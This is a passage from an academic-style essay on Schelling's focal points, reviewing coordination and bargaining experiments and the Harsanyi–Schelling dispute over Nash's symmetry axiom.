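Schelling then gave the players different interests. In one problem, A gets $3 and B gets $2 if both choose heads, A gets $2 and B gets $3 if both choose tails, and neither gets anything if their choices differ. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's.

If we pair the A's and B's at random, both choose heads with probability (16/22) × (15/22) ≈ 0.496, and both choose tails with probability (6/22) × (7/22) ≈ 0.087, so they match about 58% of the time. The A's win an average of 3 × 0.496 + 2 × 0.087 ≈ $1.66, and the B's win 2 × 0.496 + 3 × 0.087 ≈ $1.25. If everybody had flipped a coin, they would have matched half the time and each side would have averaged $1.25. The focal point therefore raised the A's average winnings by about 41 cents and left the B's average almost unchanged.

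Nevertheless, the B's who gave in were right to do so. Since 16 of the 22 A's chose heads, a B who chose heads won 2 × 16/22 ≈ $1.45 on average, while a B who held out for tails won 3 × 6/22 ≈ $0.82. The 15 B's who chose heads are better evidence for Schelling than the 16 A's who did, because the A's preferred to match on heads and the B's preferred to match on tails.

A stronger cue produced more agreement. Three players, A, B and C, each had to write the three letters in some order. If all three wrote the same order, the player whose letter came first got $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Nine of 12 A's, 10 of 12 B's and 14 of 16 C's chose alphabetical order, although it gave the C's the smallest prize. Three players, one drawn from each group, would all write ABC about 55% of the time. If they picked orders at random, they would agree one time in 36.

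In another problem, two commanders each had to choose a line on a map to send their troops to, without communicating. If the lines overlapped or left a gap, the armies would fight. A majority on each side drew their line along the river. Among those who ignored the river, Schelling counted 56 possible pairs, only one of which would have avoided a battle. The commanders could have used a road, but there were several, and the map gave no reason to choose one over another.

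The answers to another problem were nearly unanimous but hard to interpret. Two people each claimed part of $100, and they got what they claimed if the claims totaled no more than $100, and nothing otherwise. Of 40 people, 36 claimed exactly $50, and two of the others claimed $49 and $49.99. People could have claimed half because they expected their partner to see it as the obvious division, or because they thought it was fair.

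### The tax problem

Schelling's tax problem is a better test. A has an income of $100 and B an income of $150, and each knows both figures. They must pay $25 in tax between them. Each writes down how much he will pay, without talking to the other. If the two amounts add up to at least $25, each pays what he wrote. If they fall short, each has to pay the full $25.

This is the same problem as dividing a sum of money. It is as if each man had already paid $25 and the two could now share a $25 refund if they agreed on how to divide it. A man who offers to pay $10 is claiming $15 of the refund. If *a* and *b* are the amounts the two men offer to pay, their claims are compatible when (25 − *a*) + (25 − *b*) ≤ 25, which simplifies to *a* + *b* ≥ 25. The men's incomes do not appear in this calculation, and the problem differs only in the size of the prize from the $100 problem, where nine people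 in ten chose an even split.

Seven of the ten people with the lower income and five of the six with the higher one divided the tax $10 to $15, in proportion to income. Schelling argued that they chose exact proportionality, despite respectable arguments for taxing higher incomes at higher rates, because no particular set of graduated rates is obvious enough for two people to settle on without speaking.

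A variant of the problem helps to test Schelling's reading against the simpler explanation that people think a proportional tax is fair. Schelling added more facts about the two taxpayers, such as family size and spending habits, and most people in both roles went back to an even split. If they had been trying to work out a fair tax, the extra facts should have helped, or at least shouldn't have made them ignore income. But if they were looking for a signal that the other person would also pick up, the extra facts would have made income harder to single out. The result supports Schelling's reading, though he gave no numbers for the variant, and the original problem had only 16 respondents.

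In a controlled experiment from 1992, which Isoni and colleagues describe, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden used playing cards in a similar way. They dealt each of two players four cards from a pack of four aces and four twos. The four aces were worth £10 together, so players who each held some of them had to pool their cards and divide the money. Each player demanded a share, and both got what they asked for if their demands totalled no more than £10. Neither could earn anything alone, so in that sense a player with three aces contributed no more than a player with one.

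When each player had two aces, 95% demanded £5. When the aces were split three to one, only about half did (52% of those with three aces and 48% of those with one). A third of the players with one ace asked for just £2.50, but only 12% of those with three asked for £7.50, and twice as many asked for £6. The cards clearly affected what people demanded, but they also suggested two plausible divisions instead of one, and some players tried to compromise between them.

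### Three kinds of salience

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, supplied the comparison group that Schelling's questionnaires lacked. They asked people to name any flower, year, colour or positive number, among other things. Some could answer however they liked. They told the rest that they had been paired at random with somebody else in the room, whose identity they would never learn, and that their aim was to give the same answer. Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, reproduces these results:

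| Question | Free choice | Trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | Rose 35.2%, daffodil 13.6%, daisy 10.2% | Rose 66.7%, daisy 13.3%, daffodil 6.7% |
| Year | 1971 8.0%, 1990 6.8%, 2000 6.8% | 1990 61.1%, 2000 11.1%, 1969 5.6% |
| Colour | Blue 38.6%, red 33.0%, green 12.5% | Red 58.9%, blue 27.8% |
| Positive number | 7 11.4%, 2 10.2%, 10 5.7%, 1 4.5% | 1 40.0%, 7 14.4%, 10 13.3%, 2 11.1% |

People agreed much more often when they were trying to. For the year, the percentages imply an agreement rate of at most 6% among people choosing freely and about 39% among people trying to match. So similar tastes alone do not explain how often they matched.

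Economists distinguish three ways an option can stand out. An option has primary salience for a person if it comes to mind when he has no reason to match anyone, as blue did for 38.6% of the first group. It has secondary salience if he chooses it because he expects it to come to mind for others. It has Schelling salience if he chooses it because it fits a rule for picking out one option, such as "take the smallest number", and he expects that rule to occur to his partner and lead them both to the same answer. He needn't think that anyone would have named the option spontaneously.

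A rose could win in any of these ways. The colours and numbers are more revealing because the most common free choice was not the focal point. If the people trying to match had correctly guessed that most free choosers favoured blue, and had all picked it, blue would have won instead of red. The number 1 is an even clearer case, because fewer than one person in twenty named it freely, but two in five named it when they wanted to match. Either they badly misjudged what other people would name, or they were looking for an option that was the only one of its kind, as Schelling had suggested.

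People's choices alone don't show whether they relied on secondary salience or Schelling salience. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) point out that Mehta and colleagues could therefore show that people respond to the incentive to match, but not which kind of salience they used. They also ran a similar experiment with new human subjects, adding a third group rewarded for giving a different answer from their partner's. The results show that people can avoid the obvious answer as well as choose it. Averaged over the questions, the agreement rate was 31% among people rewarded for matching and 4% among people rewarded for differing, with the free choosers in between.

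These results are good evidence for premise 3 in cases where the players have no conflict of interest. The payoffs for matching on red and on blue were the same, but people still settled mostly on red.

The support for premise 4 is a little less direct. A defender of pure reason can perhaps explain the choice of 1, since a clever player might work out that it is the only number with nothing below it. Red is much harder to derive, and so is 1990, which seems to have stood out because it was the year of the experiment. Similar players in 1975 would presumably not have chosen it. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing also found differences between countries, in an experiment that Isoni and colleagues review. Players in India and the United States had to match on one of three colours, two of which gave unequal payoffs and one of which gave equal payoffs. The Indians were more likely than the Americans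 to follow a prompt towards an unequal option, while the Americans responded more strongly to a prompt towards the equal one. It would be strange to conclude that players in one country were more rational than those in the other.

This evidence shows that actual players with different backgrounds respond differently to the same cues, so a theorist who wants to advise them needs to know their backgrounds. The evidence does not prove that reasoning could never lead all rational players to the same cue.

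### Ten cents

Schelling believed that the need to agree would usually override a conflict over which outcome to agree on. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested this with small differences in payoffs in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). Two players each chose between options labelled X and Y and earned money only if they chose the same one. When every payoff was $5, 76% of people chose X, so a random pair would agree about 64% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²).

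The experimenters then kept the labels and raised one payoff in each equilibrium, so that one player did slightly better if they matched on X and the other did slightly better if they matched on Y. Isoni and colleagues give the results:

| Payoffs for a match | Players choosing X | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 and $5 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 and $5 | 48% | 47% |

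A difference of ten cents eliminated the benefit of the label. The players agreed only 38% of the time, whereas flipping coins would have produced agreement about 50% of the time. A rate that low is possible only if players in the two roles favored different options. Assuming equal numbers in each role, the figures imply that about a quarter of the players in one role chose X, and about three-quarters of those in the other.

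Oddly, with ten cents at stake, the players who stood to gain from X tended to avoid it. Both sides were apparently giving in to each other, so they failed to coordinate. With $6 or $10 on offer, most players in both roles chose the option that paid them more, and they failed again. Crawford and his co-authors explain this pattern by supposing that players reason only a few steps ahead about each other's choices.

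Perhaps people would pay more attention to the label if they had more to lose. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the stakes, making every payoff a tenth of its original size in one condition and three times its original size in another. Higher stakes made players more likely to coordinate on the labelled option when the payoffs were equal, but made no difference when they were unequal.

These findings are hard to reconcile with Schelling's heads-and-tails problem, in which heads paid player A 50% more than player B, yet most of the B's chose it. Heads may be a stronger cue than X, since 86% of Schelling's respondents chose it when interests coincided. His 22 B's may also have been an unusual group. Because his sample was so small, I would put more weight on the later experiments.

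### Claims on a table

Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, thought that players might respond to cues more readily if the game looked like bargaining. They showed two players a grid with a base for each player and some discs, each worth a sum of money. Without communicating, each player claimed the discs he wanted. If their claims didn't overlap, both players kept what they had claimed. If they claimed any of the same discs, neither got anything.

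With two discs, this is close to the game with X and Y, since each player in practice claims one disc and hopes that the other player claims the other. In some games one disc lay near each base, so the players could follow the rule "take the one closer to you". In others neither disc was closer to either player. The experimenters measured efficiency, the players' expected earnings as a share of the money on the table:

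| Values of the two discs | One disc near each player | Neither disc nearer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

A disc's distance from the players did not affect its value, but it helped them agree considerably more often when the two discs were worth 6 and 5, and somewhat more often when they were worth 8 and 3. It made no significant difference when one disc was worth ten times as much as the other. Closeness also led to systematically unequal earnings, so some players accepted the less valuable disc because it was nearer to them. Position also made agreement substantially more likely in games with four or eight discs.

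The values of 6 and 5 allow a rough comparison with Crawford's $6 and $5. Players used the cue successfully on the table but not with the letters, and the bargaining format may be the reason. But closeness was already the stronger cue when values were equal, giving 84% efficiency compared with 64% agreement for the letter X. Introducing the conflict reduced success by nearly 20 percentage points in both experiments, so the discs may have done better mainly because their success rate was higher at the start.

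In an unequal match, one player earns less than his partner and less than he would have earned at the other equilibrium. A later experiment, which Isoni and colleagues summarise, separated these two drawbacks. In its cover story, a couple must meet for dinner at one of two pizzerias, and the wife enjoys pizza more than her husband does. She gets the larger payoff wherever they meet, so he gains nothing by holding out for the other restaurant. Even with payoffs as unequal as 17 and 4, players agreed more often in this game than when each preferred a different outcome, though still less often than they did with equal payoffs. Conflicting preferences over where to meet therefore reduced agreement more than unequal payoffs did.

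A conflict of interest may weaken cues that single out a player less than cues that single out an option. In an experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, one player, Row, earned 600 points in her preferred equilibrium and 200 in the other, and her partner's payoffs were the reverse. When they chose at the same time, they reached Row's preferred equilibrium in 19% of cases. When Row chose first, but her partner chose without learning her choice, they reached it in 62%. Knowing that she had gone first seems to have been enough for him to expect her to choose her preferred equilibrium, and for her to expect him to go along with it.

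### When the players can talk

Schelling argued that focal points affect agreements even between people who can exchange offers and so don't need to guess what the other will do. He noticed that long negotiations over complicated formulas often end in something simple, such as equal shares, a round number or the terms of an earlier settlement. After the Second World War, for example, several oil-royalty agreements in the Middle East converged on a 50–50 split within a few years.

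His explanation starts from the range of terms that both sides prefer to no agreement. Within this range, either side would give way if it had to, and the other side usually knows this. Each therefore holds out for as much as it thinks the other will concede, which depends on what the other expects it to concede. The bargaining can end only when they reach a point from which neither expects the other to retreat. Someone who has been demanding 60% and comes down to 50% has an obvious place to stop. If he comes down to 49%, the other side will suspect that he can be pushed to 48%.

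Schelling's second argument concerns negotiations with a deadline. Just before the deadline, there is no time to answer another offer, so the two sides must make their last claims without communicating, as in a tacit game. If both can see that game's focal point, they can expect that outcome from the start, and neither has much reason to accept less beforehand.

This also changes where a negotiator's skill is useful. When a committee divides the costs of a joint project, it may matter a great deal whether members call their contributions "dues" or "taxes", and whether the staff have prepared figures on national income or on the balance of payments. Much of the bargaining may therefore be over before the formal talks begin. A negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can try to make it less obvious by introducing more facts, as Schelling did in his tax problem.

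Schelling applied the same reasoning to limits in war. The two sides in the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other, under an agreement that Schelling thought was largely tacit. They could have imagined other rules, such as allowing gas only against soldiers or only in defence, and some of these might have suited one side better. But unlike "no gas", each would have raised questions about exactly where the limit lay.

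These cases are suggestive, but it is hard to tell what caused any of them. An army may stop at a river because the river is easy to defend, and two governments may split revenue equally because they are equally strong. Schelling admitted that neither the negotiations nor the questionnaires would have been convincing alone. He thought they supported each other, because the questionnaires showed that details of a situation can bring expectations together, and the negotiations had the kind of results this would produce.

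Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, tested the extension. They used the table of discs again, but gave the players 90 seconds in which each could see the other's claims and change his own. The players rarely failed to collect all the money available. Among the divisions that used up all the discs, they tended to choose the least unequal one. The positions of the discs mattered mainly when two or more divisions tied as the least unequal, and then they influenced who got the larger share.

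Once players can respond to each other, the total payoff matters most, then how it is divided, then the labels. Schelling had allowed that talking might change the focal point, and efficiency and equality may themselves be focal points. But premise 3 is about details outside the payoffs, and the result does limit the influence of those details.

A conflict of interest does not make focal points irrelevant, even in open negotiation. In Roth's experiments with lottery tickets and chips, players could exchange messages, and their agreements still depended on whether the prizes were described in money or in chips. The difference may be that the discs had a known money value, so both players could see which division was the most equal. Roth's players first had to agree on what to equalise, and they could not work that out from the payoffs.

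## The symmetry axiom and the dispute between Harsanyi and Schelling

In 1950, before Schelling's book came out, John Nash published a theory meant to derive what two bargainers would agree on from their payoffs alone. The economist John Harsanyi spent part of the following decade arguing that rational bargainers must accept its answer. If Nash and Harsanyi were right, two people who understood their situation well enough would need no hints or labels to reach terms, and a theorist would need no experiments to advise them.

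### Nash's four axioms

Nash described a bargaining problem by the set of payoff pairs that two players can reach by agreeing and the pair they get if they don't. The payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent a person's choices among gambles. Suppose Carl is indifferent between $25 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. If we set the utility of getting nothing at zero, then $25 has half the utility of $100 for him. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

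A solution, in Nash's sense, is a rule that picks one outcome for every such problem. He wanted the rule to have four properties, which Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, set out as follows:

- **Efficiency.** No other possible agreement is better for one player and at least as good for the other.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping the players leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal payoffs.
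- **Independence of scale.** Changing the zero or the unit of a player's utility doesn't change the agreement.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Removing possible agreements that the rule didn't pick doesn't change the one it did pick.

Nash proved that exactly one rule has all four properties. If the players get *d*₁ and *d*₂ when they fail to agree, the rule picks the outcome (*x*₁, *x*₂) that maximises the product of their gains, (*x*₁ − *d*₁)(*x*₂ − *d*₂), among the possible outcomes that are no worse for either player than disagreement.

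Suppose Carl and Ruth can divide $100 if they agree on how, and get nothing otherwise. Ruth's utility is the money she gets. Carl's is the square root of the money he gets, which fits his indifference between $25 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, since √25 is half of √100. Nash's solution maximizes the product of their utilities, which is *x*√(100 − *x*) if Ruth gets *x* dollars. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(100 − *x*) = *x*, so Ruth gets $66.67 and Carl, being more cautious, gets $33.33. The product is then about 385, compared with 354 for an even split.

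We can see how a symmetry axiom produces an unequal division by measuring Ruth's utility in units of 66.67 and Carl's in units of √33.33, so that the proposed agreement gives each of them exactly 1. No possible agreement then gives them a total of more than 2. Consider an easier problem in which they can share a total of 2 in any way they like. That problem is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency give them 1 each. The real problem is the easier one with some possibilities removed, but 1 each is still possible, so it must still be the solution. Independence of scale then lets us convert back to dollars.

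### Harsanyi's defence

Nash's axioms do not explain why a self-interested bargainer would accept the result. Harsanyi answered by deriving Nash's solution from an older model of concessions by the economist Frederik Zeuthen. *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory* (Innocenti 2008) traces this step in a history of the debate.

Suppose Ruth demands $75 and Carl demands $50. If Ruth gives in, she gets $50 instead of $75 and loses a third of her utility, so she gains by holding out only if the chance that Carl will also hold out is below one third. If Carl gives in, he gets $25 instead of $50, and his utility falls from 7.07 to 5, or by 29%. He can tolerate less risk of a breakdown than she can, so in Zeuthen's model he makes the next concession. The player who concedes is always the one whose proposal has the smaller product of utilities (here 354 for Carl's proposal and 375 for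 Ruth's). The concessions can stop only at Nash's solution.

This argument has a gap, because Carl's 29% is the largest risk he would accept and doesn't measure the risk he actually faces. If he thought Ruth was about to give in, he would hold out. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, point out that Harsanyi closed the gap by assuming that both players expect the one with the lower limit to concede. This expectation proves correct if both players hold it.

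Harsanyi justified such assumptions by appealing to symmetry. He argued that a rational bargainer won't expect an equally rational opponent to concede more than he himself would under similar conditions. For instance, everybody would expect two rival firms with the same costs, size, market, capital and personalities to agree on equal profits.

This is a good argument. If Ruth and Carl were alike in every relevant way, what reason could Ruth have to think Carl would settle for less than she would? Carl would know of any such reason too, and it would seem to support him just as well in expecting Ruth to settle for less.

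### Eighty dollars and twenty

Schelling replied in an appendix called "For the Abandonment of Symmetry in Game Theory". He found two claims in Harsanyi's principle. The first is that every bargaining game has an outcome that any rational player can recognise as the one all rational players would recognise. The second is that mathematical symmetry determines which outcome this is. Schelling accepted the first claim for the sake of argument and asked whether the second follows from the players' rationality.

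To answer, we need a definition of rationality that doesn't mention symmetry. If the definition requires symmetry, two people who divide money unequally are automatically irrational, and we have assumed the answer.

Schelling then imagined two players, A and B, who have $100 to divide and whose utilities are proportional to money. They quickly agree that A will get $80 and B $20. This looks like a blunder by B, so we ask him to explain. He says he expected A to demand $80. He knew that A expected him to accept $20, he knew that A knew this, and so on. A describes the same expectations from his side. Their expectations were correct and consistent with each other.

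B does not seem to have made a mistake. He would have liked more money, but A was certain to demand $80, so B would have got nothing by insisting on $50.

A and B might expect to divide the money $80 to $20 because a sign on the blackboard gave those figures, or because both had read in a bulletin that two other players, A′ and B′, had divided their money that way. Schelling argues that any grounds will do if each player confidently expects the other to rely on them. An observer who would have expected $50 each can't infer that A and B are irrational. He may be irrational himself, there may be no outcome that all rational players recognise, or he may have been thinking about a different game, one without the blackboard.

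Schelling objected to his own example on the grounds that it could never happen. Counting in whole cents, there are 9,999 ways to divide $100 so that both players get something, and two people will hardly ever choose the same one by chance. They need some feature that sets one division apart, and equality is such a feature.

Schelling thought this objection conceded his point. It treats symmetry as a way to coordinate expectations, and his questionnaires had shown that people can use other ways. We therefore have no reason to assume in advance that symmetry accounts for 99% of the coordination rather than 1%, and have to find out empirically.

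The example also exposes the weak step in Harsanyi's argument. Any reason available to Ruth is also available to Carl, but a reason available to both can still favour one of them. Here, both players can read on the blackboard that A gets $80.

However, the example does not show that rational players who knew only the payoffs could arrive at $80 and $20. Schelling accepted that one might set up a game in "such sanitary fashion" that players had only symmetry to guide them. If so, Harsanyi has a good case for games of that kind, and the question is how often people play them.

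### Whose symmetry?

Mathematicians have proposed more than one solution even for a sanitary game. In 1955, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite proposed a solution to bargaining problems that conflicts with Nash's. Schelling concluded that mathematicians may not have enough of a common aesthetic to coordinate on the same outcome.

Later theorists have added to the list. Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, compare four solutions to a single problem in which player 1 can get at most 10 and player 2 at most 5:

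| Solution | What it requires | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal increments | Equal gains | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Gains in proportion to the most each could get | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Nash | The largest product of gains | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| Utilitarian | The largest total | 9.9 | 2.1 |

All four solutions treat the two players alike, so nobody, including Ruth and Carl, can use symmetry to choose among them. Nash's solution gives Ruth $66.67, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives her $61.80. If she claimed her share under Nash's solution and Carl claimed his under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, their claims would total more than $100 and both could get nothing.

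Schelling suggested that Nash's solution appeals to game theorists in real bargaining because it would work in a game of pure coordination, as a focal point for people who know mathematics. In this game, two partners see a curve showing all the efficient agreements. They both win a prize if their separately chosen coordinates meet at a point on the curve, so they have no conflict of interest. If they are mathematically inclined and the curve is blank, they may well choose Nash's point, because they need a point that is unique. If the printer has left a stray dot on the curve, they may choose the dot.

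Schelling also objected to the assumption that the players have symmetrical *moves*, meaning the same opportunities to speak, refuse and make offers. He compared it to a race for $100 in which everybody runs equally fast and knows it. The race always ends in a tie, so the rule for ties alone determines who gets the money, and nobody has a reason to run.

If the bargaining room has a turnstile that lets players leave but not return, a player can record an offer in his own favour and walk out, leaving the other to choose between that offer and nothing. If both players are equally likely to start nearest the turnstile, their prospects are the same on average. Each game still ends in an unequal division, so someone who looks only at the average will learn very little about how people play.

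### Harsanyi's answer

Harsanyi (1961) responded in *On the rationality postulates underlying the theory of cooperative games*. According to Myerson, he added a postulate of strong rationality, under which rational behaviour in a game depends only on the payoffs. The sign on the blackboard doesn't affect the payoffs, so strongly rational players would have to ignore it.

A year later, Harsanyi (1962), in *Rationality Postulates for Bargaining Solutions in Cooperative and in Non-Cooperative Games*, stated the assumptions he needed to get unique answers for all known classes of games, not only for zero-sum games and a few other special cases. He assumed that players maximise expected utility, that they compare equilibria by how good each is for the players, and that the expectations they can have about each other's strategies meet certain consistency requirements.

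Harsanyi was entitled to define a stronger kind of rationality and study it, but A and B can point out that they lose nothing by lacking it. Ordinary irrationality tends to leave people worse off by their own standards. If you prefer apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, somebody can charge you for a series of swaps that leaves you with the fruit you started with. By contrast, a player who violates strong rationality by reading the blackboard may well do better than one who refuses to look.

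Harsanyi continued the project with Reinhard Selten, and their 1988 book gives a rule that selects one equilibrium in every game. Two of the criteria it uses to compare equilibria can conflict. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is better for everybody, and risk-dominant if it is, roughly, the safer bet for players who are unsure what the others will do. In Myerson's game of friendly and aggressive approaches, mutual friendliness is payoff-dominant. But being friendly is the better choice only if the other player is friendly with a probability above 2/3, so mutual aggression is risk-dominant. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, but Harsanyi dropped it in a new theory he published in 1995. He was presumably equally rational when he held each view, so it is hard to believe that rationality determines which criterion to use.

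Relying only on payoffs also leads to worse results in very simple games. A rule that uses only payoffs gives Holmes and Moriarty no reason to choose Canterbury over Dover, so it leaves them with the random equilibrium, in which they often miss each other. A defender can say that the rule is meant for games without station names. Even so, two people who have station names should ignore it if they can do better without it.

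If every university taught Harsanyi and Selten's rule and everybody knew it, though, each player would expect the others to follow it and would usually be right to follow it himself. Myerson takes Schelling's point against Harsanyi to be that any theorist can see his own selection rule as self-enforcing once people generally accept it. The same is true of many rival rules, so the success of any one of them would depend on which rule people had been taught.

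Myerson compares the attempt to guide people to an equilibrium with political leadership, since coordinating expectations is one of a leader's basic functions. He sees Harsanyi and Selten's theory as an attempt at a neutral political theory based on a new kind of natural law, similar in scope to that of Thomas Hobbes. He likens Schelling to David Hume, who thought that general opinion might be the only standard for moral questions.

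### Where do the probabilities come from?

Kadane and Larkey (1982) posed a more radical challenge in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. They argued that game theorists should take a subjective view of probability. A player should form his own probabilities for what the others will do and choose the option with the highest expected utility, as he would when betting on the weather. On this view, it matters much less whether a game is zero-sum, and somewhat more whether it is played once or repeatedly.

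Suppose, for example, that B is sure A will demand either $80 or $50, and assigns probability *q* to $80. If B claims $20, he gets it in either case. If he claims $50, he expects $50(1 − *q*). He should therefore claim $20 if *q* is above 0.6 and $50 if it is below, so his only difficulty is determining *q*.

Kadane and Larkey thought that the theory of rational choice does not determine what value B should give *q*. As the philosopher Isaac Levi summarises their position in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, it is an empirical question whether the other players are rational, whether they think B is rational, and what they want and believe. B should use whatever evidence he has. Rational players who do this need not end up in a Nash equilibrium.

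Harsanyi replied the same year in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. He said that Kadane and Larkey were discarding important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. In his view, the purpose of a solution concept is to work out what that information implies. He thought the theory could help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect complete rationality.

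Harsanyi was right that this information can be valuable. In the prisoner's dilemma, knowing that the other player is rational and cares only about the payoffs lets us predict that he will be aggressive. But the same knowledge about A doesn't give B his *q*. A rational A will demand $80 if he is confident that B will claim $20, and $50 if he is confident that B will claim $50. B therefore knows that A's demand will fit A's expectations, but not what those expectations are. Harsanyi needed his extra postulates to get from there to a particular number, and those postulates were what Schelling had disputed.

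Kadane and Larkey went further than Schelling, but they left out how two people's expectations converge, which Schelling wanted to explain. If A thinks B is very likely to claim $20, while B thinks A is very likely to claim $50, both can follow Kadane and Larkey's advice perfectly and get nothing.

### Testing the axioms with lottery tickets

An experiment can show whether ordinary bargainers behave as if they accepted Nash's axioms, and whether those who don't are making a mistake. It can't refute the axioms as ideals, because they are about rational players.

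In 1975 Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen had pairs of students bargain face to face, ten pairs in each condition. Asked to divide a dollar, all ten pairs split it equally. When the experimenters barred one player from taking more than 60 cents, all ten pairs still split it equally, as the axiom on irrelevant alternatives requires. In another condition, they gave each pair 60 chips, worth one cent each to one player and two cents each to the other. If utility is proportional to money, this changes only the scale of the payoffs, and Nash's solution gives each player 30 chips. All ten pairs divided the chips 40 to 20, so each player earned 40 cents.

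Roth and Malouf wanted a test that didn't depend on how people value money, so their experiments used lottery tickets. On the standard theory, a player who either wins his prize or doesn't has a utility equal to his chance of winning, however cautious he is. The size of the prize affects only the unit of his utility, so under Nash's axioms it shouldn't affect the outcome of the bargaining.

In their first experiment, in 1979, students bargained anonymously through computer terminals. The prizes were either $1 each, or $1.25 for player 1 and $3.75 for player 2. In some games player 2 could take at most 60 of the 100 tickets. Nash's solution predicts an equal division of tickets in every game. To equalise expected winnings when the prizes are unequal, player 1 needs 75 tickets and player 2 needs 25, a difference of 50. The table gives the average number of tickets by which player 1's share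 exceeded player 2's:

| What players knew | Equal prizes | Equal prizes, player 2 capped | Unequal prizes | Unequal prizes, player 2 capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both prizes | 0.0 | 1.9 | 34.6 | 21.6 |
| Only their own prize | 0.0 | −1.3 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

Nash's prediction was very good when players didn't know each other's prizes, and poor when they knew that the prizes were unequal. This knowledge didn't change Nash's description of the game. If we take utilities to be chances of winning, the uncapped game is symmetric in utilities, so the players who knew the prizes were unequal violated the symmetry axiom itself.

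Roth and Malouf's 1982 experiment counts against the idea that Nash's theory works whenever people know only their own stakes. Players divided chips worth money, and in some games each chip that went to player 2 used up as much of the total as two chips for player 1. Nash's solution would give player 1 about 37 more chips than player 2. But players who knew only the value of their own chips took nearly equal numbers, with average differences between 2 and 7 chips.

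These bargainers liked equality, and to that extent Harsanyi's instinct about symmetry was sound. But they equalised whatever they could both see, which was money in some games and tickets or chips in others. Someone who knew only their utilities could not have predicted which. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, adds that when the prizes were unequal and both players knew them, the agreements clustered around two focal points, equal chances and equal expected winnings. The average falls between the two partly because some pairs settled on one and some on the other.

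*The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982) examined whether the players were just making mistakes in the experiment with prizes of $20 and $5. When neither player could be sure what the other knew, $5 players who knew both prizes demanded more tickets than those who didn't know the other prize. They got better terms when they reached agreement, but they reached it less often, and the two effects cancelled out. Neither group of $5 players could have gained by behaving like the other. As with B, an observer would struggle to find an irrational bargainer here.

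### Training people to expect a division

Roth and Schoumaker came close to testing the $80 and $20 argument directly. Each of their subjects played 25 identical games over lottery tickets, in which one player's prize was $40 and the other's $10. In two of the three groups, the opponent in the first 15 games was really a computer. Its play led one group to expect that the $40 player would get about 20% of the tickets, and the other to expect an equal division. Members of the control group played one another from the start. In the last ten games, all subjects played people from their own group and could see how each opponent had behaved in games 11 to 15.

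The groups continued to divide the tickets differently once the computer was gone, though they should have converged if the payoffs determine what rational bargainers do. When players reached agreement, the $40 players averaged 27% of the tickets in the group trained on 20–80, 50% in the group trained on equal division, and 43% in the control group, with no significant change over the ten games. Players met opponents who expected the same division they did, and so had no reason to change their minds. Each trained group failed to agree in 9 of 50 games, and the control group in 15, though a difference that small could be chance.

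This is good evidence that one game can support different stable expectations, but weaker evidence for Schelling's more extreme example. With prizes of $40 and $10, the 20–80 division equalises expected winnings, so the computer was reinforcing a division that already made sense to people. Roth and Schoumaker didn't try to train anyone to accept a division that had no rationale, and each group had only ten members.

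Binmore and his colleagues did try less attractive divisions, and their results are more favourable to Nash. They used Nash's demand game, in which each player names a demand and gets it if the two demands are compatible. Normally every efficient division is an equilibrium of this game. Nash eliminated most of these equilibria by making the boundary between compatible and incompatible demands uncertain, so that demands slightly beyond it have some chance of success. A player who raises his demand by 1% then weighs a 1% larger prize against a greater risk of getting nothing. Both players are content with their demands only near Nash's solution, the point where a 1% gain for one means a 1% loss for the other.

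Groups of 12 subjects played ten practice games against the computer, which steered them towards one of the four solutions in the table above, and then 40 games against one another. The training worked at first, but groups that had learned equal increments or the utilitarian solution moved away from it, and all the groups ended close to exact equilibria of the game. The typical subject was optimising to within a fraction of a penny. Afterwards, subjects tended to say that whatever division their own group had reached was fair.

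So payoffs can override a convention if people have plenty of practice and the convention isn't an equilibrium. This limits what expectations can do, but it doesn't justify the symmetry axiom, because the blurring had already removed most of the equilibria that a convention might have chosen between. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions were both among the equilibria that remained, so the experiment couldn't distinguish between them. Schelling knew about the blurring argument and thought it suggestive, though "in no sense logically necessary". If there is no blur, players may still use the idea of one as a clue, like any other.

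### What equilibrium theory took from Schelling

Myerson thinks that game theory eventually absorbed Schelling's criticism. Harsanyi's interest in games without binding agreements first appeared in print in a footnote in his 1961 paper, where he responded to Schelling by promising to extend his theory to them. He later developed a theory of equilibrium for players who lack information about one another, and Selten developed one for games that unfold over time. In Myerson's view, they and others were building the tools that Schelling's examples had shown to be missing.

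Myerson also fits Nash's bargaining theory into this framework. If players can cooperate only by settling on an equilibrium together, a theory like Nash's can explain which equilibria become focal because of their payoffs. A shared idea of justice can also make an equilibrium focal. It can guide even completely selfish people, because someone who expects others to act on it usually does best by going along. In his appendix, Schelling had said something similar about Nash's point.

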